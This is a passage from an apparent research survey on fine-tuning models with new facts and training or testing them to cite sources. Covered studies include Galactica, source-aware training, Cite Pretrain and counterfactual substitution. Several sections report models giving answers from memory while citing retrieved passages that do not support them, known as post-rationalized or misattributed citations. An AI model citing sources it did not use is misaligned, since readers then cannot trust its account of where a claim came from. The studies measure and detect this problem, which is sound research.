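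Accuracy on that attribute more than halved for people the model already knew, falling from 55% to 25% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell only slightly. When the team replaced some of the facts about an attribute and kept the remaining known ones, accuracy fell slowly at first, but when they removed the known ones, even a small number of new facts reduced it severely. A training set in which the model already knows 95% of the facts can therefore still be harmful if the other 5% includes all the set's facts of one kind.

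Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy more on questions that shared the original task's wording than on questions that shared its meaning. In a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task and by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even when the original asked whether it is odd. It fell by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

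Dang and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by finishing training with a batch of known facts, which made up 20% of all the examples. Accuracy on the biographical questions then came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when the team mixed them in throughout training. These tests covered only old facts, so a developer would also need to check that the model still answers questions about the new facts correctly after the final batch.

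Continued pretraining isn't necessarily safer. In a version of the experiment that used next-word prediction on question-and-answer text, the damage was mild after a short run but severe after more weight updates. With ten times as much data, recall of birth years was 13% if the training text contained unknown birth years and 82% if it didn't.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found an even worse pattern in a very small model (44 million parameters) trained only on invented biographies. When they trained it on biographies of new people, its recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss of recall but not the initial collapse.

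Larger models probably don't behave this way, at least at the low learning rates developers normally use. If they did, early stopping would be useless. The PaLM model that Gekhman and colleagues trained entirely on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at its early stop, which probably also came after a few hundred steps. Part of the small model's collapse may also have been temporary, like the one Palit and colleagues observed.

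The two 2025 papers differ on where the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after learning new facts, and that holding the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the harm. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable and reproduced the collapse in a toy network without attention, so they attribute the collapse to the feed-forward layers. The freezing results support Zucchet and colleagues' explanation, because training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. But changes in those layers also alter the signals that later attention layers receive, so both groups could be describing the same damage at different points.

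### What this could mean for a dietary corpus

Facts about food are probably vulnerable to interference. A model has already learned a lot about oatmeal, tofu and salmon, so a new table of nutrient values would overlap heavily with what it has learned, as Bergadena does with Milan. The questions would also share most of their wording ("How much protein is in 100 grams of…?"), and for some nutrients the model might have learned almost no values. Training long enough to fix the whole table in the weights could therefore reduce how often the model answers correctly about other foods, or about the same foods' effects on health. This is an inference from results on towns and invented biographies, and there appears to be no published test of it on dietary data.

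Changes to guidelines add a further difficulty because a new sodium limit, for example, contradicts a fact the model may already have learned. These experiments mostly taught models facts they lacked. Gekhman and colleagues avoided false answers about real subjects because replacing a fact may work differently from adding one. A developer would want to replace the old limit without changing anything else the model has learned about sodium, which could be difficult if the facts are stored in overlapping ways.

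A direct test would take fairly little effort. A developer could write 500 questions about food and health that the new corpus doesn't cover, and grade them before fine-tuning with the 170-answer method, which would require 85,000 short answers. Repeating the questions graded highly known or maybe known after each training pass would show how many answers the model had lost. The developer should also ask about the new nutrient values, because a model that has learned none of them may still get a perfect score on the first set of questions.

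## Training a model to cite its own training documents

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model's weights, but it doesn't give readers a source to check them against. Some developers have tried to fix this by training on facts and their sources together, so that the model can produce internal citations, which name a training document without looking it up. Meta made an early and very public attempt in 2022 with Galactica, a language model for science.

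### Galactica

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica, a model of up to 120 billion parameters, from scratch on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text. Papers supplied 83% of the tokens and general web pages only 1%. The team wanted to understand clearly what went into the model, and left out papers from some low-impact journals. This was source restriction at the training stage, on a much larger scale than in any of the dietary systems.

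They also rewrote the references. A reference in a paper is often just a number, or a name and a year, so a model can learn little from it. The team replaced each one with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, placed between two special markers. A user could then type a sentence followed by the opening marker, and the model would write a title. The team also tried alphanumeric codes. Titles gave more accurate citations, although small models were more likely to make them up.

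The table gives the percentage of correct references from the largest model and from two search systems.

| Task | Galactica | Search by matching words | Search by meaning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 51.9 | 30.9 | 27.6 |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 69.1 | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| Fill in a missing reference in a paper held out of training | 36.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

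Taylor and colleagues took this as evidence that language models could replace storing and searching documents. But Galactica could invent a title, whereas a search system returns a real paper even when it fails. In the third task, which is closest to ordinary use, 63% of its references differed from the one in the paper, though some may have been reasonable alternatives. It also favoured popular papers, though this bias shrank as the models got larger. The team still thought the largest model would need additions before production use.

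The curated corpus did little for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the largest Galactica model scored 26%, compared with 21% for OPT, a larger general model. The team concluded that bad training data can't be the only reason models do poorly on this test.

Galactica also learned which papers researchers tend to cite after a given sentence, because its training text was full of their references. This is slightly different from internal citation. Galactica could correctly cite a paper that was never in its corpus, so a correct reference doesn't show where it learned the claim.

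Meta put a demo of Galactica online two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta promised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write wiki articles, among other things. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that Galactica credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said its output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Meta withdrew the demo on November 17, 2022, after three days. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reports that the code stayed available and that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public response.

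These accounts describe striking failures but give no error rate. They fit the team's own results, since a model that picks the expected reference about a third of the time will make many mistakes when it writes a whole article.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa and colleagues set a narrower goal, which was to get a model to name the document that had taught it a fact. They used invented facts, so that each one had exactly one correct source, and a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their method, source-aware training, works as follows:

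1. **Write the documents.** Each of the 100,000 documents mixes facts about two to four invented people, such as their employers and birthdays. Its identifier joins the first three letters of their surnames, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston is "bro-goo-aus-joh".
2. **Continue pretraining on all the documents.** The identifiers are now part of the text. The model makes ten passes over the documents, including versions with the sentences in a different order.
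3. **Train on questions about half of the documents.** Asked where Lora Johnston works, the model learns to answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the document's identifier.
4. **Test on the other half.** The model has read these documents in step 2 but has never practised answering questions about them.

The results depended heavily on where the identifier went. When it appeared only at the end of each document, the model answered questions about the test documents well but could rarely cite them. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model learned to predict the identifier from a complete document, whereas in the test it had only a question and a single fact. When the identifier appeared only at the beginning, the model also failed at citation, and its answers were worse.

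One remedy was to have the model recite the rest of the document after answering and then write the identifier, so that the identifier follows the same text as it did in pretraining. For example, after naming the university that one invented person attended, the model adds the next sentence in the document, about someone else's career at Apple and Oracle, and then the identifier "bus-kem-val". This recall step made citation work reasonably well with only one identifier per document, but the model has to write more text for every answer. Reciting a long clinical guideline would be impractical, although a short passage might be enough.

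The other remedy was to repeat the document's identifier after every sentence. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of those (hits at 1). It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions.

Repetition increased the number of pretraining tokens by about 80%. It also did the most damage to the model's general fluency, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text (how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better). Perplexity rose even without identifiers, because the invented biographies don't resemble normal prose, but it rose more when the training text was full of strings like "bro-goo-aus-joh". The recall step did less damage to fluency.

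These identifiers make the task a bit too easy, since a question about Lora Johnston already contains "joh". Khalifa and colleagues checked whether the model exploited this and found that it gave mostly different citations for different people with the same surname. Their test with random eight-digit identifiers is more convincing, because the model could not guess those from a question. Hits at 1 fell only to 39.8%, so most of the model's success came from a learned link between facts and documents.

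Documents with more facts were harder to cite. Reordering the sentences within a document improved both the model's answers and its citations, but copying a fact into several different documents improved only the answers. This suggests that citations may be poor for dietary guidance, where the same sodium limit appears on many different pages.

### Practice at citing real documents

*Cite Pretrain* moved from invented biographies to about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and 7,182 documents from RepliQA. The RepliQA documents are fictional and were written after the models' original training, so the models could have learned their facts only from the new training. The team used each document's title as its identifier. In a preliminary test on scientific papers, a small model trained on the papers with their titles ranked the right title first for 53.3%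 of them. When the identifiers were structured numbers instead, the model ranked the right one first for only 2.0%.

The simplest method, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each 768-token chunk and relies on the model to make the connection. Active indexing adds synthetic text, written by other language models, in which facts and titles appear together in many different ways. It has two parts:

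- **Forward augmentation** trains the model to go from a source to its facts. A language model picks up to ten people, places or other items from a document, then writes questions and answers about each one that mention the document's title.
- **Backward augmentation** trains the model to go from facts to their sources. Software groups two to four related chunks from different documents. A language model then writes a question that requires several of them, and an answer with a title after each claim.

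Synthetic text can contain mistakes. The published example of forward augmentation is about the director Jack Arnold, and one of its answers places the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s, although it first aired in 1971. A model trained on this answer would learn to attribute a false statement to a real document.

Forward augmentation produced 1.28 billion tokens and backward augmentation 1.47 billion, so the synthetic text was seven times as long as the original corpus. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on all the text took 320 hours of computing on a high-end GPU, compared with 43 for passive indexing. The team then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers with citations. The table shows citation precision for Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

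| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer training only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward augmentation | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward augmentation | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Forward and backward | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
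| GPT-4.1, with three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Passive indexing achieved almost nothing on the papers and the fictional documents. Repeating the title after every fact did no better, even though a similar approach had worked for Khalifa and colleagues. Their documents expressed each kind of fact in one fixed sentence, while real documents vary and real questions paraphrase them. Active indexing raised precision from 2.4% to 32.6% on papers and to 24.4% on RepliQA. That is a big improvement, but it still means that about two-thirds of the citations to papers and three-quarters of those to RepliQA were wrong. (The true figures are probably slightly better, because the score counts only one document per question as correct.)

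Larger models did better. With active indexing, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 34.8% on papers and 30.8% on RepliQA, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached 39.3% and 36.2%.

The Wikipedia scores are weaker evidence of the training's effect, because models already know many Wikipedia titles and the title is usually the name of the topic. In another preliminary test, a model with no extra pretraining named the right article for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% correctly, so it could often guess which article contained an answer it didn't know.

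GPT-4.1 answered questions much more accurately than the Qwen model. It scored 93.0 on the papers, compared with 66.6, but none of its citations matched. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the team couldn't limit its output to real titles, and a language model had made up titles for some of the web pages that GPT-4.1 could not have known. The papers had their real titles, so its failure to cite any of them correctly is better evidence that a model can know a subject well without being able to name its sources. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, and newer models might do better.

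#### Remembering a title and using it

To find out why passive indexing failed, the team gave models trained on RepliQA less and less of a document and asked for its title. The table shows the percentage of first choices that were right.

| What the model was given | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more passes | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Part of the document | 5.8 | 10.6 | 72.8 |
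| A question and the correct answer | 8.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 |

With more passes, the passively trained model got much better at recognising a full document but slightly worse at citing one for an answer. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same failure with identifiers at the end. A developer who tested only whether the model could match documents to titles would badly overestimate its ability to cite them for answers.

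Rephrasing the facts in the synthetic text wasn't enough either. Without examples of citing, the model did worse than with active indexing. It apparently needs training on naming the source of a claim that is worded differently from the original.

### Real titles, wrong documents

Both studies limited citations to real documents. While the model is writing a citation, the software blocks any token that wouldn't continue an identifier on a permitted list. For example, if the only permitted title beginning with "How much" is the American Heart Association's "How much sodium should I eat per day?", then once the model has written those two words, the software forces the rest of that title, whatever the claim was about.

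Restricting citations to permitted titles rules out invented sources, such as the apparently nonexistent CDC page that Llama cited for its advice on protein. But the model would then have had to attach a permitted title to the same advice, whether or not that document supported it.

Without further training, limiting the titles a model can cite prevents invented references but not misattributed ones. In the question-answer-only row of the earlier table, every title the model cited was real, but only 0.6% of its citations to papers were correct. *Cite Pretrain* mentions earlier studies in which up to 91.4% of chatbots' references were fabricated, and 24–46% of the genuine ones didn't match the claim.

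The wrong citations in *Cite Pretrain* were of several kinds:

- **A title that sounds right.** For a question about how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The correct document was about Boston's infrastructure plans.
- **An unrelated title.** A sensible answer about why online communities decline as they grow repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.
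- **The wrong collection.** The model gave the correct date for a basketball game in Copenhagen but cited Wikipedia's article on the city, which doesn't mention the game. The fact came from a RepliQA document about intramural sports.

These mistakes may be harder to catch than invented references, because a reader who finds a real document with a plausible title may not open it. Adding "no source found" to the permitted list, with training examples that use it, could help, but neither study tested this.

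The Copenhagen answer also shows that a model can recall a fact from one document and name another. Even when the named document contains the fact, the model may have learned it from a different one. RepliQA largely avoids this problem because its facts are fictional. For real facts, a direct test would be to train a second model without the cited document and see whether the answer changes, but repeating this for many documents would take a lot of compute.

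### Combining memory with search

*Cite Pretrain* also compared internal citation with retrieval. Internal citation needs no search system when the model answers, while a standard retrieval setup gives the model about 130 times as many input tokens per question. But a retrieval system can use documents published after the model was trained.

The team tested two ways of combining the actively indexed model with retrieval. In the joint version, they fine-tuned the model to read retrieved documents, judge whether they were sufficient, and draw on both the documents and its memory. The fallback version first tried ordinary retrieval and used the joint model only if the documents seemed insufficient. The table shows the percentage of RepliQA questions each system answered correctly. "Good search" finds documents by meaning, and "poor search" takes 80% of its results from a weaker search that matches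 words.

| System | Good search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Retrieval only | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| Joint | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| Retrieval with fallback | 62.5 | 32.9 |
| Best answer from memory or retrieval | 70.5 | 41.8 |

The last row shows a hypothetical system that always chooses correctly between memory and retrieval. With good search, the fallback version barely beat retrieval alone, although the hypothetical system shows there was room to improve. Memory was right and retrieval wrong on 8.3% of the questions, but the fallback version got only 6% of those right. It seems to have accepted retrieved documents that looked sufficient but weren't.

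Memory helped a lot when search was poor, but that search was so poor that retrieval alone scored below the 24.8% the passively indexed model achieved without any documents. Irrelevant passages presumably misled the model or kept it from answering. An organisation with a small, well-organised collection should be able to build much better search. For the 15,000 words of Heart Association guidance in the earlier study, there would be little reason to train a model to cite from memory.

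Others have trained models to search for references instead of remembering them. *ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter model search tools and a passage from a scientific paper, and asks it to find the work cited there. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate by 10.4 points. The task resembles Galactica's third, but the test deliberately includes sources that weren't in the training examples, on which a model that cites from memory would usually fail. *ATTRICITE* leaves checking whether the source supports the passage to a separate, later step.

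### Does a smaller collection make citation easier?

The most direct evidence in *Cite Pretrain* on narrowing the corpus comes from a second experiment. The 7-billion-parameter model had a citation precision of 24.4% on RepliQA after training on the mixed corpus, and 46.7% after training on RepliQA alone. Several things changed at once between the two runs, so the narrower corpus may not explain all of the gain.

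| | Mixed corpus | RepliQA only |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | about 390 million tokens | 8.9 million tokens |
| Synthetic text, as a multiple of the original | 7 on average | up to about 16 |
| Titles to choose from | tens of thousands | 6,822 |
| Citation precision on RepliQA | 24.4% | 46.7% |

On RepliQA alone, precision kept rising as the team added more synthetic text, up to the largest amount they tried. An appendix reports two smaller runs on RepliQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These used only backward augmentation, with 34 and 40 million tokens, or about four times the original text. Precision was 30.6% with text written by GPT-4.1-mini and 25.3% with text from a much smaller model. Both were below the 36.2% Llama reached on the mixed corpus with both kinds of augmentation.

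Heavier augmentation may not explain the whole gap, because the average of seven may be misleading for RepliQA. The amount of synthetic text depended more on the number of documents than on their length. Forward augmentation, for example, used up to ten items per document. RepliQA's documents average 1,236 tokens and the scientific papers 5,013, so RepliQA probably received more than seven times its own length in synthetic text. If every document in the mixed corpus had received an equal share, RepliQA's multiple would have been around 20, at least as high as in the run on RepliQA alone. The true figure is probably lower, since short documents have fewer chunks for backward augmentation to start from, but the paper doesn't give it.

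The shorter list of titles may be another cause, and would be a real benefit of narrowing. A model limited to RepliQA's titles can't mistakenly cite Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen. But a developer could get this benefit without a narrow training corpus, by shortening the list of permitted titles when the model answers.

The model also wasn't simply picking the title that sounded most relevant. The team used a program to rank all 6,822 titles by how closely they matched each question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title was among the closest matches and still about 40% when it was far down the list.

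No published run changes the size of the corpus while keeping the synthetic text about RepliQA the same. Two experiments would help:

- Take the model trained on the mixed corpus, permit only RepliQA's titles, and measure precision again. This requires no new training and would show how much of the gap comes from the longer list.
- Train one model on RepliQA and its synthetic text, and another on exactly the same material plus the rest of the corpus. With the same permitted titles for both, any remaining difference would come from the extra documents.

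Until someone runs those experiments, the evidence is much stronger for giving a model practice at citing than for narrowing its corpus. Narrowing could still help indirectly, because a developer with a fixed budget can give the model more practice on each document when there are fewer of them.

The narrow training also had a drawback. The team trained five versions of the model on RepliQA, each on the same number of tokens, then tested them on other material.

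| Training on RepliQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Trivia questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 56.0 |
| Documents without titles | 32.2 | 50.8 |
| Passive indexing, titles | 54.3 | 49.5 |
| Passive indexing, numbers | 60.2 | 49.2 |
| Passive indexing, repeated titles | 39.8 | 51.2 |
| Active indexing | 26.5 | 50.5 |

All five versions scored about 5 to 7 points below the original model on trivia, even after fine-tuning on trivia questions. Most of this loss came from training on the fictional documents, with or without titles. Active indexing raised perplexity less than training on the plain documents did, perhaps because its synthetic text was more varied. The team argues that the perplexity changes reflect a shift in style more than a loss of knowledge, since the five versions had similar trivia scores. That is a fair reading of the differences between the versions, but it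 doesn't explain why they all scored below the original model.

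## Citations to passages the model did not use

Retrieval puts the documents in the prompt, so a model can cite them without remembering their titles. But the model can still post-rationalize, answering from its weights and then citing a passage that agrees. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often six small open models answered from their weights when they had passages to use, by changing facts in the passages and asking the same questions again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from the weights, and most of these still had a citation.

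### Changing a number and asking again

The method is called counterfactual substitution:

1. Software retrieves five passages for a question, and the model writes an answer with citations.
2. The software picks a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any number that also appears in the question, because the model could copy it from there.
3. It replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
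4. The model answers the same question again, using the edited passages.
5. If the new answer contains the false number, the software labels the claim as coming from the passages. If it contains the original number, the label is memory.

In an invented example, a nutrition service retrieves five passages about sodium, one of them titled "The 2,300 mg sodium limit". The model answers, "Adults should eat less than 2,300 milligrams a day [1]." A tester changes 2,300 to 2,000 in all five passages and the title, then asks the question again.

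| Second answer (invented) | Label |
|---|---|
| "Less than 2,000 milligrams a day [1]." | Passages |
| "Less than 2,300 milligrams a day [1]." | Memory |
| "Less than 1,800 milligrams a day [1]." | Undetermined |
| "Less than 2,000 milligrams a day [1], but this may be an error, as the usual limit is 2,300." | Passages, with an objection |

The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. About 70% of the answers contained a suitable number. The rates below exclude undetermined cases, which made up 19% to 24% of the total.

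| Model | Claims from memory (%) | 95% interval | Memory-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 | 66 of 70 |

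The rate rose with size in the Qwen family, presumably because larger models remember more. The evidence for this rise comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, since the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had about the same rate. Model family mattered at least as much as size, because Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages (93% to 98%). In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 1037 but cited two of those passages.

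The same model's rate was 4.5% on the ELI5 questions (four memory-based claims) and 2.4% on questions with lists as answers (three claims). These counts show that the problem occurs elsewhere but are too small to show how common it is.

### Clues left in the passages

Abbas and colleagues first ran the test without changing the passage titles, which badly distorted the results. For example, after the software changed 2016 to 2029 in the text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", the title still showed the original year, so a model that read the year there appeared to be using memory. In 31% to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory, the original number was still visible in a title or in the question.

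The correction reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On the list questions, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

Less obvious clues could remain, such as a statement in a sodium passage that the limit is about a teaspoon of salt, from which a model could work out 2,300 milligrams. The software would also need to be improved for dietary text, because it sometimes splits a number at its comma and reads 4,000 as 000.

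### The size of the change

The main experiment moved most dates by 18 to 40 years. The team repeated it on two Qwen models with smaller and larger changes.

| Change to the date | 7 billion parameters: from memory (%) | 14 billion parameters: from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18–40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120–200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The test therefore partly measures how believable the false date is. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, even though the test counts this as a failure to use the passages.

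*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found a similar pattern in questions that included drug doses. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams without a document. It accepted the correct figure of 30 when a reference page gave it, but it also accepted a false figure of 45. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300, the model kept its answer of 20.

Changes to real guidelines are usually plausible, so the rates for the smallest change are probably the better guide for diet and medicine.

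The 7-billion-parameter model also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples, 12.6% of the time with four examples compared with 5.4% with none. Abbas and colleagues suggest that examples teach a model to cite more, which gives it more claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of memory-based claims, but not a larger share. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

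### When the model objects

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the number in the passages with a comment that it seemed wrong. One answer, for example, gave the edited passages' date of 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. The 7-billion-parameter model did this once and Llama five times.

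Impossible dates explain few of these objections. Four-fifths of them involved an ordinary year, and the model still objected 43 times when the dates moved by only two to five years.

Abbas and colleagues count these objections as answers from the passages, because they do report the passages' number. That choice is reasonable, but it strongly affects this model's result. Its rate of answering from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0% if the objections were left out, and to about 47% if they were counted as memory.

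Human raters also found these cases difficult. Three graduate students judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label 83% of the time (kappa 0.66), while pairs of students agreed with each other 75% to 81% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the answer to the model's memory and the software attributed it to the passages. Fifteen of those answers followed the passage but included an objection to it. By the students' standard, the published rate is too low. Nobody checked the final labels for the other five models.

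An objection is probably the most useful response for a reader because it reveals the disagreement. It would be less welcome after a real guideline revision, because it would cast doubt on a correct new limit.

### Why an entailment check missed the problem

Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could tell the memory-based claims from the passage-based ones. They compared each claim with all the passages and kept the highest support score. The average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Three other entailment models did little better, and checking only the cited passage gave 0.53 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

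They explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound in ordinary use. If the cited page supports the claim, even a perfect support check will pass the citation.

But the argument doesn't explain this experiment's result, because the entailment models were given the edited passages, which contradicted the memory-based claims. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 memory-based claims and for 96.5% of the passage-based claims that had citations. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have reached an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model instead gave the memory-based claims a higher average support score than the passage-based claims (0.33 compared with 0.21).

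The entailment models apparently overlooked the changed numbers. *NumPert* (2025) reports that language models used for fact-checking were also highly vulnerable to altered numbers. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers are poor at comparing numbers. The argument that support checks can't establish provenance rests on logic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

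Another approach is to run the model on its own answer twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without them. Software then compares how certain the model is at the position of the disputed number. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token, and rises as the model spreads it over more tokens.

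Suppose for simplicity that each number is one token. Without the passages, a model gives 2,300 a probability of 90% and one other number 10%, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Adding the passages raises the probability of 2,300 to 99% and lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits, a fall of 0.39 bits. For an unfamiliar nutrient, the model might start with four equally likely numbers, which is 2 bits of entropy. If the passages make one of those numbers much more likely and lower the entropy to 0.08 bits, the fall is 1.92 bits. A small fall suggests that the model could already produce the answer without the passages.

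This comparison had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. A similar comparison averaged over the whole sentence reached 0.67, because most words in a sentence give no evidence of where the number came from. Removing one passage at a time and measuring the effect on the answer's probability averaged 0.61. Removing a passage changes that probability little if another passage or the model's memory can still supply the number.

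A model can use a passage even when it could give the fact without it. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the number without any passages for 220 claims, but not for another 205. When given edited passages, it answered from memory for 13.2% of the 220 claims and 2.9% of the 205. It followed the edited passages for the other 191 of the 220 claims. Among those 220, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

The passages also seem to add little to the measurement. For the five larger models, entropy without passages had an average AUROC of 0.77 on its own, the same as the comparison, so the method works almost entirely by measuring what the model already knew.

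In practice, a detector also wouldn't be told which number in an answer to examine. Checking every number reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Assume that 8% of claims come from memory, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of those claims) and 80% specificity (it correctly leaves 80% of the others alone). For 1,000 claims:

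| Where the claim came from | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 | 64 |
| Passages | 920 | 184 |
| Total | 1,000 | 248 |

Only 64 of the 248 flags are right, or about one in four. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 64 of the 920 passage-based claims, which requires a specificity of 93%.

Abbas and colleagues had the same problem with their detector. They flagged the most suspicious claims first and tried different limits on how many to flag. If missing a memory-based claim is as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. At best, 45% were right, for the 14-billion-parameter model, so by this measure flagging did more harm than good for all six models.

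Flagging is easier to justify if a missed claim is worse than a false alarm. If it is c times as bad, flagging helps when more than 1/(1 + c) of the flags are correct. With c = 3, the threshold is 25%. With errors weighted this way, the best flagging policy reduced their total by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but by 7% or less for the other models.

A ratio above 1 seems reasonable in medicine, since a false alarm only leads the reader to check a sound citation. But it is unclear what the reader would gain from a correct alarm. If the cited passage agrees with the claim, reading it can't show whether the model used it.

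### The earlier figure of 57%

Wallat and colleagues reported in 2024 that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again to see whether the model would cite that passage for the phrase. The model did so for 12% of random passages, 57% of passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of passages it had cited for something else.

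These numbers aren't comparable with the 1.2% to 15.7%, because the two tests detect different faults. Adding a phrase tests how the model chooses its citations, since a model may get its answer from one passage and cite another whose words match. Changing a number tests where the answer came from. The 57% also comes from the test condition that produced the most failures, so it isn't an estimate of how often citations go wrong in normal use.

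Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the phrase test on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Abbas and colleagues used. When they inserted four words from an answer into a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

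The researchers also added a control that the original study lacked. By a loose count, when the model had already cited a passage for something else, it cited the altered version 79% to 90% of the time. Because the model had cited all of these passages before the change, the count mostly reflected how the researchers had selected them. The 55% in the 2024 study may partly have the same cause.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search systems that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on web text. The study would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the rewards didn't depend on which passage the model cited.

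### Adding citations after the answer

Some systems write the whole answer first and add citations afterward. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing during writing. On the ALCE questions, the more advanced system that added citations afterward found 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited during writing. It also scored higher on citation correctness, which combines precision and recall (42% compared with 21%). On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% compared with 75%) but found fewer of the expected sources (27% compared with 74%).

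Saxena and colleagues recommend trying after-the-fact citation first in high-stakes uses, but their scores don't measure whether the answer came from the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, because the system chooses them independently of how it produced the answer. Citing during writing doesn't guarantee that the model used the passage either. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that a process running in parallel with answering can determine whether Llama 3.1 cites.

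After-the-fact citation may be good enough for a dietitian who only wants a passage to check the answer against. But a search for supporting passages may miss one that contradicts the answer.

### Edited dates and small models

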